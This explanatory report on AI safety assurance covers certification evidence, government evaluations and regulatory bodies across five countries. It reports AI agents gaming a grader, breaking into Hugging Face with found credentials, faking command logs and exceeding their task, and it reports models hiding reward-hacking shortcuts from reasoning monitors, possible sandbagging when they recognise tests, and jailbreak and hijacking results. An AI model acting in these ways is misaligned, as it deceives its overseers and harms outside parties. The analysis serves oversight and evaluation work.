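A small failure rate also adds up when many people use the same product. *What is an acceptable risk?*, from Fraunhofer's institute for cognitive systems, makes this point about driver assistance. One death in a billion hours sounds negligible to a driver. But if 100,000 cars each use the system for 1,000 hours, that adds up to 100 million hours, and the chance of at least one death is about 10%.

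That calculation treats failures as separate events, but with a shared model they may all happen at once. If an update made the chatbot confuse milligrams with micrograms, all 270 answers that day might be dangerous. At the earlier rate, two or three people would die. If the company fixed the fault overnight, those answers would add less than 0.3 percentage points to the year's error rate, too small a change to detect with a 90% pass mark.

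HSE sets a separate limit for accidents that kill 50 or more people because the average risk to individuals is a poor guide to disasters. Testing can't show that a system meets this limit, since showing that such accidents happen no more than once in 5,000 years would take about 15,000 years without one. Engineers have to work out how the disaster could happen and add a safeguard to prevent it. For the chatbot, the safeguard could be an ordinary program that blocks any dose above the published maximum for the patient's age and weight. Developers could check every entry in the program's table of maximum doses, and a bad update to the chatbot wouldn't affect how the program works.

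## Does a sound process or a good test result show that a system is safe?

Because tests cannot rule out very rare failures, people who approve systems also look at how the makers worked. The case for relying on this process assurance is short:

1. Organisations that follow a sound process build safer systems.
2. An auditor can tell from an organisation's records whether it followed one.
3. A good audit is therefore a reason to think that the system is safe.

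The case for outcome assurance, which relies on measuring what the system does, is just as short:

1. The test measures the harm that people care about.
2. The system behaves in use as it does in the test.
3. A good test result is therefore a reason to think that the system is safe.

Both arguments are reasonable if their premises are true. There is some evidence about each premise, and it is mixed.

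### Do certified companies do better?

ISO 9001 is a standard for how companies manage quality, much as ISO/IEC 42001 is for how they manage AI. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) studied nearly 1,000 companies in California, some of which had adopted ISO 9001.

Companies that seek certification differ from others in many ways, so simply comparing the two groups would have been misleading. In the data, only about six companies in 1,000 adopted the standard in a given year. Levine and Toffel used the companies' recorded characteristics to estimate how likely each one was to adopt it, then compared the adopters with companies that had been about as likely to adopt it but hadn't.

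Far fewer of the adopters went out of business in the following years. Among the survivors, sales, employment and pay also grew faster at the adopters. Their injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of their injuries did not.

These results show that certified companies tend to do better, but they are weaker evidence that certification is the reason. Matching can only account for recorded characteristics, so it might miss, for example, an ambitious new manager who both applies for the certificate and rescues the company. A certificate can also attract customers who buy only from certified suppliers, which would help a company survive even if its products stayed the same.

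More fundamentally, the study didn't measure the safety of the companies' products. A maker of inspection machines can be profitable and look after its workers even if its detectors miss glass. The study's closest measure of safety was worker injuries, and the effect on them was small. A direct study would run the same bags through detectors from certified and uncertified makers and compare the miss rates. ISO/IEC 42001 was published only in December 2023, so researchers have had little time to follow the companies that adopted it.

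A buyer who knows nothing else about two makers can still reasonably prefer the certified one, but certification alone is far too little evidence to justify confidence in a particular detector.

### Auditing an art installation

The Fraunhofer catalog should provide more direct evidence, because its questions are about one application. *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2025) tests the catalog on RIOT, an art installation that shows an interactive film about a riot. A webcam photographs the viewer's face, and a model classifies the expression as angry, afraid, calm or surprised, which determines how the film continues.

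The audit relied on what the developers had published, including articles, code documentation and a TED talk. The developers had moved on to other work years earlier, although the lead developer answered some questions. Nobody had disclosed exactly which model the installation used, so the auditors had to assume it was the standard one from a free software package called EmoPy.

They examined two of the catalog's six dimensions, reliability and fairness. They judged that the system could pass on reliability with better testing and documentation. It was much further from passing on fairness, because the developers had not decided which groups of people to compare or how to compare them.

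The audit was good at finding work that nobody had done. However, the catalog never calls for the assessor to examine code directly, and Autischer and colleagues found it time-consuming, with some nearly duplicate questions. *From Skill Extraction to Multistakeholder Recommendation* (2026), a paper on fairness in job matching, likewise describes the catalog as "documentation-heavy" but useful for revealing missing documents and unclear system boundaries.

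The same researchers then rebuilt the model to test and improve it. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2026) reports that the rebuilt model classified about 54% of faces correctly, roughly twice the rate expected from guessing. But it typically gave its chosen emotion a probability of only 27%, when 25% would mean that all four emotions were equally likely. Its entropy, which measures how close the four probabilities are to equal, was 1.38, just below the maximum of about 1.39 (the natural logarithm of 4). The earlier audit had missed this because the documents gave only the model's accuracy.

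The researchers improved the model and the data, and assessed it again.

| Measure | Rebuilt model | Improved model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 54% | 68% |
| Typical probability given to the chosen emotion | 27% | 79% |
| Accuracy for women and men | (not measured) | 70% and 66% |
| Accuracy for Caucasian, Asian and African-American faces | (not measured) | 70%, 67% and 62% |
| Accuracy for people aged 70 and over | (not measured) | 46% |

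The researchers concluded that the improved model met the catalog's requirements for both reliability and fairness. That conclusion is debatable, because accuracy was above 68% for people under 70 but only 46% for older people. They left this gap because they couldn't find more photographs of older people, who are not the installation's main audience. The researchers built the model, judged which gaps were acceptable and assessed the model themselves. Their decision to leave the gap was sensible for an art project, but an outside assessor might have limited the approval to viewers under 70.

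They also counted the higher probabilities as an improvement in reliability, but a high probability is useful only if it matches how often the model is right. If 79% is the average over all the model's answers, the model is now overconfident, because it is right only 68% of the time.

The low figure of 27% may partly reflect how the researchers rebuilt and trained the model, and may not be a fault of the original. The rebuilt model has about 1,700 parameters, while the 2025 paper lists 15,640 for the original. The rebuilt model was also trained using cosine proximity, which does not make a model's outputs behave like probabilities.

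Still, the two audits help show what assessors can learn from records. The documents showed that nobody had checked fairness, but someone had to run a model to find out how it treated older faces. Autischer and colleagues describe documentation and technical testing as complementary.

### What the DeepSeek evaluation measured

A test can reassure people only about the harms it measures, and governments choose to measure different harms. On 30 September 2025 NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published an evaluation comparing three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American models, three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports the main results.

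| What CAISI tested | Result |
|---|---|
| Complying with openly malicious requests after a common jailbreak (a technique for getting round a model's safeguards) | 94% for DeepSeek's most secure model, 8% for the American models |
| Following malicious instructions meant to divert an agent from its task | DeepSeek's most secure model was 12 times as likely to do so |
| Repeating inaccurate or misleading narratives of the Chinese Communist Party | DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many |
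| Software engineering and cyber tasks | The best American model solved over 20% more than DeepSeek's best |
| Cost of similar performance | One American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best |

CAISI ran the agents in a simulated environment. Those that followed the malicious instructions sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' login details.

The American government had an interest in these results. In its AI Action Plan, it had ordered CAISI to evaluate Chinese models and assess the state of international competition. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in the announcement that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind." Such an interest can influence which tests the evaluators choose and which results they put first, though it doesn't make the figures wrong. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models, so outsiders could repeat some of the work,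 but not all of it, because some of the benchmarks were private.

CAISI's later reports contain some findings that are less convenient for the government. For its 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4, CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's published result on one benchmark to rule out errors in its own set-up. It put the typical American lead at about eight months, a smaller gap than "trailing far behind" suggests. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June 2026, was probably the most capable downloadable model at the time, and that it appeared to resist jailbreaks and hijacking better than other downloadable Chinese models.

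The 2025 figures do not measure how well Chinese regulation works. CAISI ran downloaded weights on its own computers instead of using DeepSeek's online service, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. A service that has completed China's filing may have filters around the model, staff who monitor it and the power to suspend users, none of which come with the download. GB/T 45654-2025 also took effect a month after CAISI published its results, although an earlier technical document contained similar requirements.

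For people who download the models, on the other hand, CAISI tested the right thing. Downloads of DeepSeek's models from sharing platforms had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025. A company that builds an assistant on one of these models has to supply its own safeguards, and would learn little from DeepSeek's service in China having passed an assessment.

Even a perfectly fair comparison would leave the two governments disagreeing about some answers, because they count different things as failures.

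| What the model does | CAISI's tests | China's 31 risks |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats a misleading official account of a political event | Failure | Probably acceptable |
| Gives an accurate account that officials think harms the national image | Acceptable | Failure |
| Promotes terrorism after a jailbreak | Failure | Failure, if the assessor tries the jailbreak |
| Sends a user's password to an attacker while working as an agent | Failure | Hard to detect by judging the text of answers |

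A DeepSeek model could therefore earn a high qualified rate in China and a poor result from CAISI without either assessor making a mistake. Each result is valid for the harms its assessor looked for, and "safe" is too vague to summarize either.

The better scores of the American models also need careful interpretation. CAISI reports that in a public contest to hijack agents built on 13 leading models, at least one attack succeeded against each model. In earlier work on hijacking, CAISI found that an updated Claude model was much more robust against previously tested attacks, but warned that attackers can look for weaknesses specific to the new model.

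### A better score from a worse model

Developers sometimes have a convenient measure of a problem that is hard to measure directly. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can search this text for signs of cheating. For example, a model asked to write a sorting program might write that it could pass the tests by copying the expected answers into the code. Researchers call such shortcuts reward hacking, because the model earns its training reward without doing the task.

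Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the written reasoning too. During training, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A developer who watched only the frequency of shortcut-related terms would have thought that the penalty was working.

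A rough calculation shows how misleading the 61% was. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them without mentioning it. A 26% rise would bring the total to 126 at the end, with about 46 unmentioned. The unmentioned shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled, while the mentioned ones fell only from 89 to 80. The model wrote far less about shortcuts, but it still mentioned most of them.

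Google also looked at a comparable run after removing the visibility of the reasoning. In that run, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which supports the view that the penalty caused the drop. But this evidence comes from one small run and one comparison, so the effect could be much larger or smaller in a large model.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) uses the example to explain why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. An auditor who read only that policy would have found nothing wrong, because the penalty reached the reasoning by accident. The auditor would have had to examine the settings of the training run itself to find the mistake. A tester could have found its effects by comparing the reasoning with the solutions, but not by counting suspicious words.

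Some models may also be able to keep things out of their reasoning without such a penalty. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), a set of comments on the forum LessWrong, points to a benchmark that measures how well models can control what they write in their reasoning. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher than all current models, but nobody knew this when Google released it because the benchmark did not exist yet. A model with this ability doesn't necessarily use it to hide anything, but its clean reasoning is weaker evidence of good behaviour than it looks.

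### Models that recognise a test

Unlike the vegetable detector, a language model can sometimes detect that an input is part of a test, either from the wording of a question or from a scenario that seems artificial.

TC260 raised this problem in its 2026 framework. OpenAI uses the broader term "metagaming" for reasoning about oversight or feedback outside the scenario the model has been given. It found that such reasoning increased in games and in tests of ability and alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend). For instance, a model might work through a customer's request and then consider what a grader would want to see.

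OpenAI says that metagaming is not harmful in itself. A model can guess that it is being graded and still do the task honestly. But a model would need this kind of reasoning to deliberately evade its monitors. OpenAI also warns that, as training continues, the reasoning may stop being readable in what the model writes. Developers could then find fewer mentions of tests, even if the model recognised tests as often as before.

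A larger sample does not solve the problem of a system recognising that it is being tested. For the pharmacy chatbot, even 3,000 test answers without a dangerous mistake are weak evidence of safety unless the test questions resemble customers' questions. If the chatbot recognises test questions and answers them more cautiously, another 30,000 such questions would only give a more precise estimate of how it behaves in tests.

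The company could reduce the problem by testing with real customers' questions, with their spelling mistakes and missing details, and by having a pharmacist check a random sample of live answers. This works for common mistakes, but it is a poor way to find out whether a model would help with a terrorist attack, because the model would already be in use when the problem was found.

The problem is especially difficult when a low score is reassuring. If a chatbot does badly on a medical exam, its developer has a strong reason to investigate, because the chatbot will lose customers. But a model that does badly on a test of weapons knowledge looks safer, and its developer can release it with fewer safeguards. Google's assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks includes a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance. Developers who rely on a low score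 need some evidence that the model can't do the tasks it failed.

### Which failures each kind of evidence finds

| Failure | Records of the process | Tests of behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody checked whether the emotion detector was fair | Show that the work is missing | Show nothing, because nobody ran the test |
| The detector is much worse at reading older faces | Show at most that the data contain few older people | Show the gap, if the photographs are labelled by age |
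| A model obeys malicious requests after a jailbreak | Show whether anyone looked for the problem | Show it for the jailbreaks that testers tried |
| A penalty affects the written reasoning by accident | Show it, if someone checks the actual settings | Show its effects, if testers examine the solutions too |
| A model behaves better when it recognises a test | Might show that training rewarded such behaviour | Can miss it, or even make the model look safer |

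Records are most useful for finding gaps in the work and for judging whether to trust a test. Readers cannot tell from a score who wrote the questions, whether the developers trained the model on them, or how many times the model failed before it passed. Tests show whether the work succeeded. The people who did the work may be too confident to question that, as happened with the Nimrod's safety case.

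Process evidence and test results also deserve different weight when they disagree. A maker's certificate is no reason to buy a detector that misses ten of 100 fragments in a fair test. If the detector finds all 100 but the maker can't say where the test bags came from, the buyer should pack new bags and test it again.

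## Who examines frontier models in each country, and with what powers?

Few buyers could repeat a developer's tests of a frontier model, which is a foundation model at or near the highest level of capability available. They would need specialists in fields such as cyberattacks or biology, and often a version of the model that isn't available to customers. Public bodies in all five countries do some of this testing, but developers can refuse to deal with several of them. The table shows the situation in early December 2026.

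| Country | Main body | Must developers cooperate? | Access | What it publishes | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | AI Safety Institute | Only a general duty, without penalties | What developers agree to | Guides and some joint test results | No |
| Germany | EU AI Office | Yes | Documents and, if necessary, the model and its source code | Guidance and a list of the models with the strictest duties | Not in advance, but the European Commission can have a model withdrawn |
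| UK | AI Security Institute | No | What developers agree to, sometimes with safeguards off | Many of its test results | No |
| US | NIST's testing centre, and the National Security Agency for cyber capabilities | Not under federal law | What developers agree to | No recent reports on models | No, but the Commerce Department took two models offline in June 2026 |
| China | Cyberspace Administration of China | Yes, if they serve the public | Assessment reports, details of training data and technical help | Names of approved services | Yes, for public services |

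### Japan

The Japanese government founded its AI Safety Institute in February 2024 and placed the secretariat in the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body that also works on cybersecurity. The institute mainly writes guides. One lists ten things to check in a system built on a language model, including harmful output, fairness, robustness and data quality. Another explains red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. The institute has also tested models with its foreign counterparts, for example to see how well safeguards work in languages other than English.

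No law requires a developer to give the institute a model. The AI Promotion Act, in full force since 1 September 2025, requires companies to cooperate with the government's AI policies but contains no penalties. The government can investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights, then offer guidance or advice to the companies involved. Most frontier models come from American and Chinese companies, so Japan depends on the voluntary cooperation of foreign developers.

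### The EU AI Office

German authorities supervise most AI systems in Germany, including high-risk ones, but only the European Commission, through its AI Office, can enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. If the Bundesnetzagentur suspects that a model breaks these rules, it can ask the Commission to act.

The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. It sets stricter duties for models with "systemic risk", which a model is presumed to have if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold. It must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents.

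A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet these duties. Developers that sign it examine each model for four risks: cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They decide beforehand how much of each risk would be unacceptable, and report their findings to the AI Office by the time they put the model on the market. Developers set these limits themselves, as under NIST's framework, but have to justify them to a regulator. In 2025 Meta refused to sign and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, but both remain subject to the Act.

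The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, though models already on the market by 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The AI Office can demand documents from the provider. If these are insufficient, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so, with access through a programming interface or to the source code. The Commission can then order the provider to reduce the risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

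The AI Office receives a report before a model is released but does not have to approve the release. If a developer misjudges a danger, the office may discover the mistake only after the model is in use, and a recall can't retrieve weights that people have downloaded.

### The UK AI Security Institute

The UK government set up the AI Security Institute in 2023 as a research organisation, and it is now part of the technology department, DSIT. After about two years, the institute had studied more than 30 frontier systems. It has no legal right to see a model and no power to delay its release, so it relies on agreements with developers.

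These agreements can give the institute better access than an ordinary customer has, including to models with their safeguards switched off. In return, developers get expert testing and some credit for openness. But a developer could stop cooperating after an embarrassing result, and the institute would have no legal means of continuing its tests.

The AI Security Institute's influence comes largely from what it publishes. It has recorded rapid progress by AI models in tests on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where people and programs can attempt attacks without harming anyone. On an earlier range called "The Last Ones", which requires a 32-step attack on a simulated company, it found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The next best model completed 16 steps on average.

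### Twelve attempts on Zero Energy

The institute then built a harder range, Zero Energy, and used it to test three OpenAI models. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on 1 December, describes Zero Energy as an imitation company network with no planted way in. Its designers had considered likely attacks and had the security design reviewed. When a route is planted, a model may succeed because it has seen similar puzzles. On Zero Energy, the models had to find unintended weaknesses without human help.

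| Model | Result |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Broke in on all 12 runs |
| GPT-6 Astra | Broke in on all 11 completed runs |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every run |

An unrelated infrastructure problem stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve of its runs, so we can be 95% confident that its true success rate on this network is at least 78%.

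The fastest of these runs took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Slower runs probably cost more, but a security consultant would charge many times $50 for a day's work. The $50 doesn't include the cost of getting a model without safeguards, which may be the hardest part for a criminal.

The institute had switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such work, so its results don't show what a customer could do with the public version. No security staff were watching the network, whereas a real company's staff might notice an intruder within five hours. A mistake in the set-up also gave the models more initial access than intended. If GPT-5.6 Sol also had this extra access, its failures suggest that the access alone was not enough to break in. Repeating the test without the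 mistake would still be useful.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The advice is sensible despite the caveats, because defenders need time to prepare and other developers may soon have equally capable models.

### A dangerous capability is not a quality mark

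A high score on Zero Energy means that the model could do serious harm if used maliciously, whereas high scores on most of the tests described so far were a good sign for the buyer.

Occasional success also matters differently in the two kinds of test. A vegetable detector that worked on three days out of ten would be useless. But an attacker can keep trying, and a model that succeeds in 30% of independent attempts has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten. The three successes on the earlier range were therefore enough to establish the capability. Failures are much less informative, because a model that fails twelve times in a row could still have a success rate of about one in five, and it might do better with other tools or more time.

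Such a result mainly helps decide how strong the safeguards need to be. OpenAI rates a model's cyber capability as "Critical" if, for example, the model can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI's preliminary evaluations of Astra could not rule out that level, and the company stepped up its testing of safeguards and security. The institute's test gives outsiders more than OpenAI's word as evidence of what the models can do, but it doesn't establish whether the safeguards are good enough.

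To estimate the residual risk, someone would also need to know how often attackers get past the safeguards, how likely they are to steal the model, and how often defenders stop an attack in time. This information would not help the vegetable factory decide whether GPT-6.2 Astra can answer its cleaners' questions.

### Federal bodies in the United States

The British institute's American counterpart is the NIST centre that evaluated DeepSeek's models. It was called CAISI at the time and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the centre has no permanent head and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. The centre has also stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

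Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political staff could soften the centre's findings to please the industry, while others think that being closer to the president could bring it more attention and money. Publishing the findings would do a lot to settle the dispute, because outsiders could then judge the work.

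The centre depends on voluntary agreements. Under earlier agreements, NIST was to receive major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after their release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests, and that some frontier companies had no such agreement.

President Trump added a separate process on 2 June 2026 with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order told agencies to create a classified test of cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. This section of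 the order authorises no compulsory licence or approval for new models. The Congressional Research Service notes that the process will have gaps if major developers decline to take part or if 30 days is too short to find the risks.

The White House finalised the voluntary framework in August but had not released it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Keeping the test questions secret is reasonable, since developers could otherwise train their models for them, but it is less clear why the public can't know what developers have agreed to.

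The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, so nobody outside the agency can catch errors. It proposes federally funded research centres as independent assessors, since they already have secure facilities and don't depend on developers for money. Government agencies would still make the final decision. This would take time and resources, but it would give the process some of the independent challenge that British safety cases depend on.

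### How two models went offline

Ten days after the order, the government showed it could take a model off the market without a licensing system. On 12 June, Anthropic disabled Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 after the government ordered it to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including those living in the US. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that a letter from the Commerce Department required a licence to export the models or transfer them within the country. Anthropic said it had to cut off every customer to make sure it complied.

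Anthropic said the government was worried about reported ways to bypass the models' safeguards, but described the weaknesses as minor and common to other models. The government published neither the order nor its reasons. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely legal basis. The Act allows the Commerce Department to tell a company privately that it needs a licence for an activity that may involve weapons of mass destruction. The department had often used this power for semiconductor exports to China, but never so broadly.

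Anthropic announced on 30 June that the US government had relaxed the controls. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that global access to Fable 5 was back. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the US government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

The episode makes "voluntary" a slightly misleading word for the federal system. A developer can decline to share a model with NIST or the NSA but can't be sure the Commerce Department won't interfere with its release. Other developers learned little about how to avoid the same treatment, because the government published no standard that Anthropic had failed to meet.

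### State laws

In the US, states have imposed legal duties on frontier developers, but Congress has not. Of three such state laws, only California's SB 53 is already in force, as of January 2026. According to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025), the law requires certain developers to publish a safety framework, post a report before making a new frontier model available to others, send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state, and report critical safety incidents.

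Developers must normally report an incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, according to the law firm Kilpatrick Townsend (2025). Large developers must also send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally. China's GB/T 45654-2025 imposes no such duty.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the reasoning behind California's SB 53. Companies have most of the expertise, so they design the safeguards and disclose their evidence, and public bodies check their claims. The checking is less developed. Officials receive documents under the law but not the model itself, and Singer and colleagues say the state still needs to strengthen its ability to evaluate models.

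New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and the reports are exempt from the state's public records law (Bot Mutiny, *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters*, 2026). California's incident reports are also confidential, though the state will publish anonymised yearly summaries. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026).

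Illinois went further on verification. Its law, signed on 6 July 2026, requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they comply (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the audits start in 2028 and argues that the three similar laws amount to a national standard in practice. A compliance audit is a form of process assurance, which can show that a developer ran the tests it promised to run, although the developer chose those tests.

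None of the three laws requires a developer to get government approval before releasing a model. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that compulsory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. That argument is persuasive against rules that prescribe particular tests, since these soon become outdated, but less persuasive as a reason to deny officials access to the model.

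### China

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) can keep a model from the Chinese public because a service that could influence public opinion must complete a filing with the regulator. Under the 2023 Interim Measures, providers must also cooperate with inspections by explaining where their training data came from, how people labelled it and how the algorithm works, and by giving inspectors technical help. The authorities can order a provider to suspend its service.

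Several bodies supply the CAC with expertise. TC260 writes the standards, and the national computer emergency response centre (CNCERT) and the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies have helped write the AI safety frameworks. China's AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025, is a network of research institutions that represents its members in discussions with foreign safety institutes but has no regulatory powers.

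The duties in the Interim Measures depend on whether a service is public and what influence it could have, not on the model's capabilities. A modest chatbot and a frontier model go through the same filing, and the Measures have no computing threshold like those in the EU and New York. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, calls for stronger monitoring of AI risks but does not prescribe tests for frontier models. The CAC therefore has much stronger control over release for prohibited content than for dangerous capabilities.

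### Old frameworks and new institutions

China's oversight of frontier models grew most directly out of its existing system, since the same regulator, filing procedure and standards committee cover every public chatbot. Japan's oversight partly extends its work on machine learning quality. AIST, which wrote the quality guidelines, is a partner of the AI Safety Institute, and the institute's checks on robustness and data quality resemble those in the guidelines.

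The British institute and the UK's assurance profession have separate origins, although DSIT is responsible for both. The institute employs government researchers to look for dangerous capabilities, while the roadmap is meant to help private firms check many kinds of AI for paying clients. Someone who can audit a recruitment system would not necessarily know how to build Zero Energy.

In the US, the testing centre belongs to NIST, the agency that wrote the risk management framework, but the president gave the NSA the decision on cyber thresholds and left NIST a consulting role. NIST's work could still influence frontier developers through California's SB 53. According to the official digest of the law on CalMatters' website, large developers must describe how they incorporate national and international standards into their safety frameworks.

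The EU regulates general-purpose models and high-risk systems in the same Act, but in separate chapters with different supervisors. A Fraunhofer assessor examines one application, while the AI Office examines the model inside it. The Act connects the two by requiring model providers to tell companies that build on their models about the models' capabilities and limitations. This duty may matter more to a German factory with a cleaning assistant than the Commission's power to recall the model, because the factory's engineers can use the information to choose a model and plan their own tests.

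## What happens when each approach is applied to a frontier model?

Suppose a company has trained a general-purpose agent that writes software. A customer asks it to replace an old ordering system, and it works on this for three days, taking about 20,000 actions such as reading files, running commands and downloading other people's code. A person checks on it once a day. Before the company put the agent on sale, its engineers used it for months and gave it access to the company's servers.

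The five countries' main documents don't discuss an agent like this in any detail. The table entries and the later judgements about where each approach would fail are therefore inferences from what each document requires or recommends for other systems.

| Approach | What the developer would have to do | What others would learn | Assumption that fails first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Build safeguards around the model and have people check its work | How the whole system should limit harm | The agent can't get round the safeguards |
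| Germany | Describe the application and give evidence on six dimensions | How well the agent does the described job | The agent does only the described job |
| UK | Argue in writing that the agent is safe enough | Why the developer believes this | Outside experts can see enough to find the flaws |
| US | Choose a risk tolerance and measure the agent against it | Only what the developer publishes | The developer can tell when it has crossed its own limit |
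| China | Pass tests on sampled answers and file the service | Whether the answers contain the listed risks | Serious harm shows up in sampled answers |

Two cases from 2026 help test these inferences. In one, AI agents broke into another company's computers during an evaluation. In the other, outside reviewers examined a developer's argument that its models posed little risk.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

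In July 2026 OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent attacks software through a given weakness. The agent has to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to isolate each one from the others. Some tasks had no solution, which the benchmark's builders hadn't intended.

METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, investigated what happened next. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how agents, many of them with impossible tasks, found they could leave messages for each other on an internal server for software packages. About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files this way. Within hours they had worked out how to calculate the flags without attacking anything. But they wrongly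 believed the scoring program would also check how they had got the flags, so they began looking for ways to fool the program.

The search led some of them to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, where they hoped to learn how the scoring worked. One agent found working login details on the internet, and about 700 agents eventually joined the attack. Of the 533 that had been on the message board for at least four hours beforehand, more than 90% joined quickly. Yet METR found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task.

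At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts that METR examined contained false entries, in which an agent appeared to run one command while running another. All the cases METR saw were small tests of the technique. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, wrote that the false entries rarely seemed aimed at deceiving people; their target was the scoring program.

OpenAI had told these agents to attack software, so the case is weaker evidence about an agent that builds ordering systems. But nobody told them to attack Hugging Face, which they did to get a passing score. An agent that builds ordering systems will also sometimes get a task it can't complete.

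### Japan's safeguards, within the agent's reach

If the software agent deleted the customer's order records, the customer might go out of business. AIST's table rates this risk AISL 4 if nobody can prevent the mistake and AISL 3 if a person is monitoring, and either level calls for a redesign. If a person checks everything, the rating falls to AISL 2. AIST did not write the table for systems like this agent or the pharmacy chatbot, but its 2025 guideline on generative AI also relies on safeguards around the model.

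A person who spent 30 seconds on each of the 20,000 actions would need 167 hours, or more than four working weeks, to check three days' work. The developer would probably ask for approval of only the most dangerous actions. If there were 200 of these, checking them would take less than two hours. But a program would have to select them, and the person would never see a dangerous action that the program missed.

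The vegetable factory's safeguards have the advantage that the detector can't alter them. A sieve removes stones from the peas whatever the detector does. An agent that can run commands, however, may be able to change the software meant to limit it. OpenAI provided the package server so that its agents could install software, and the agents used it to coordinate with each other. Some also tampered with the system that carried out and recorded their commands. METR notes that an agent had to take visible steps to set up this deception, so a careful reader of the transcript could still have noticed it, but only if they knew what to look for.

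The developer could fix much of this by giving each agent its own package server and storing the logs on a machine that no agent can reach. It could require human approval before an agent deletes data or uses new login details. It would also have to test these safeguards with a capable agent that tries to get past them, because a test with a cooperative agent would show very little. The extra computers and testing cost money, but delay is probably the bigger drawback, because an agent that needs approval at night may have to wait until morning.

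### Germany's described application

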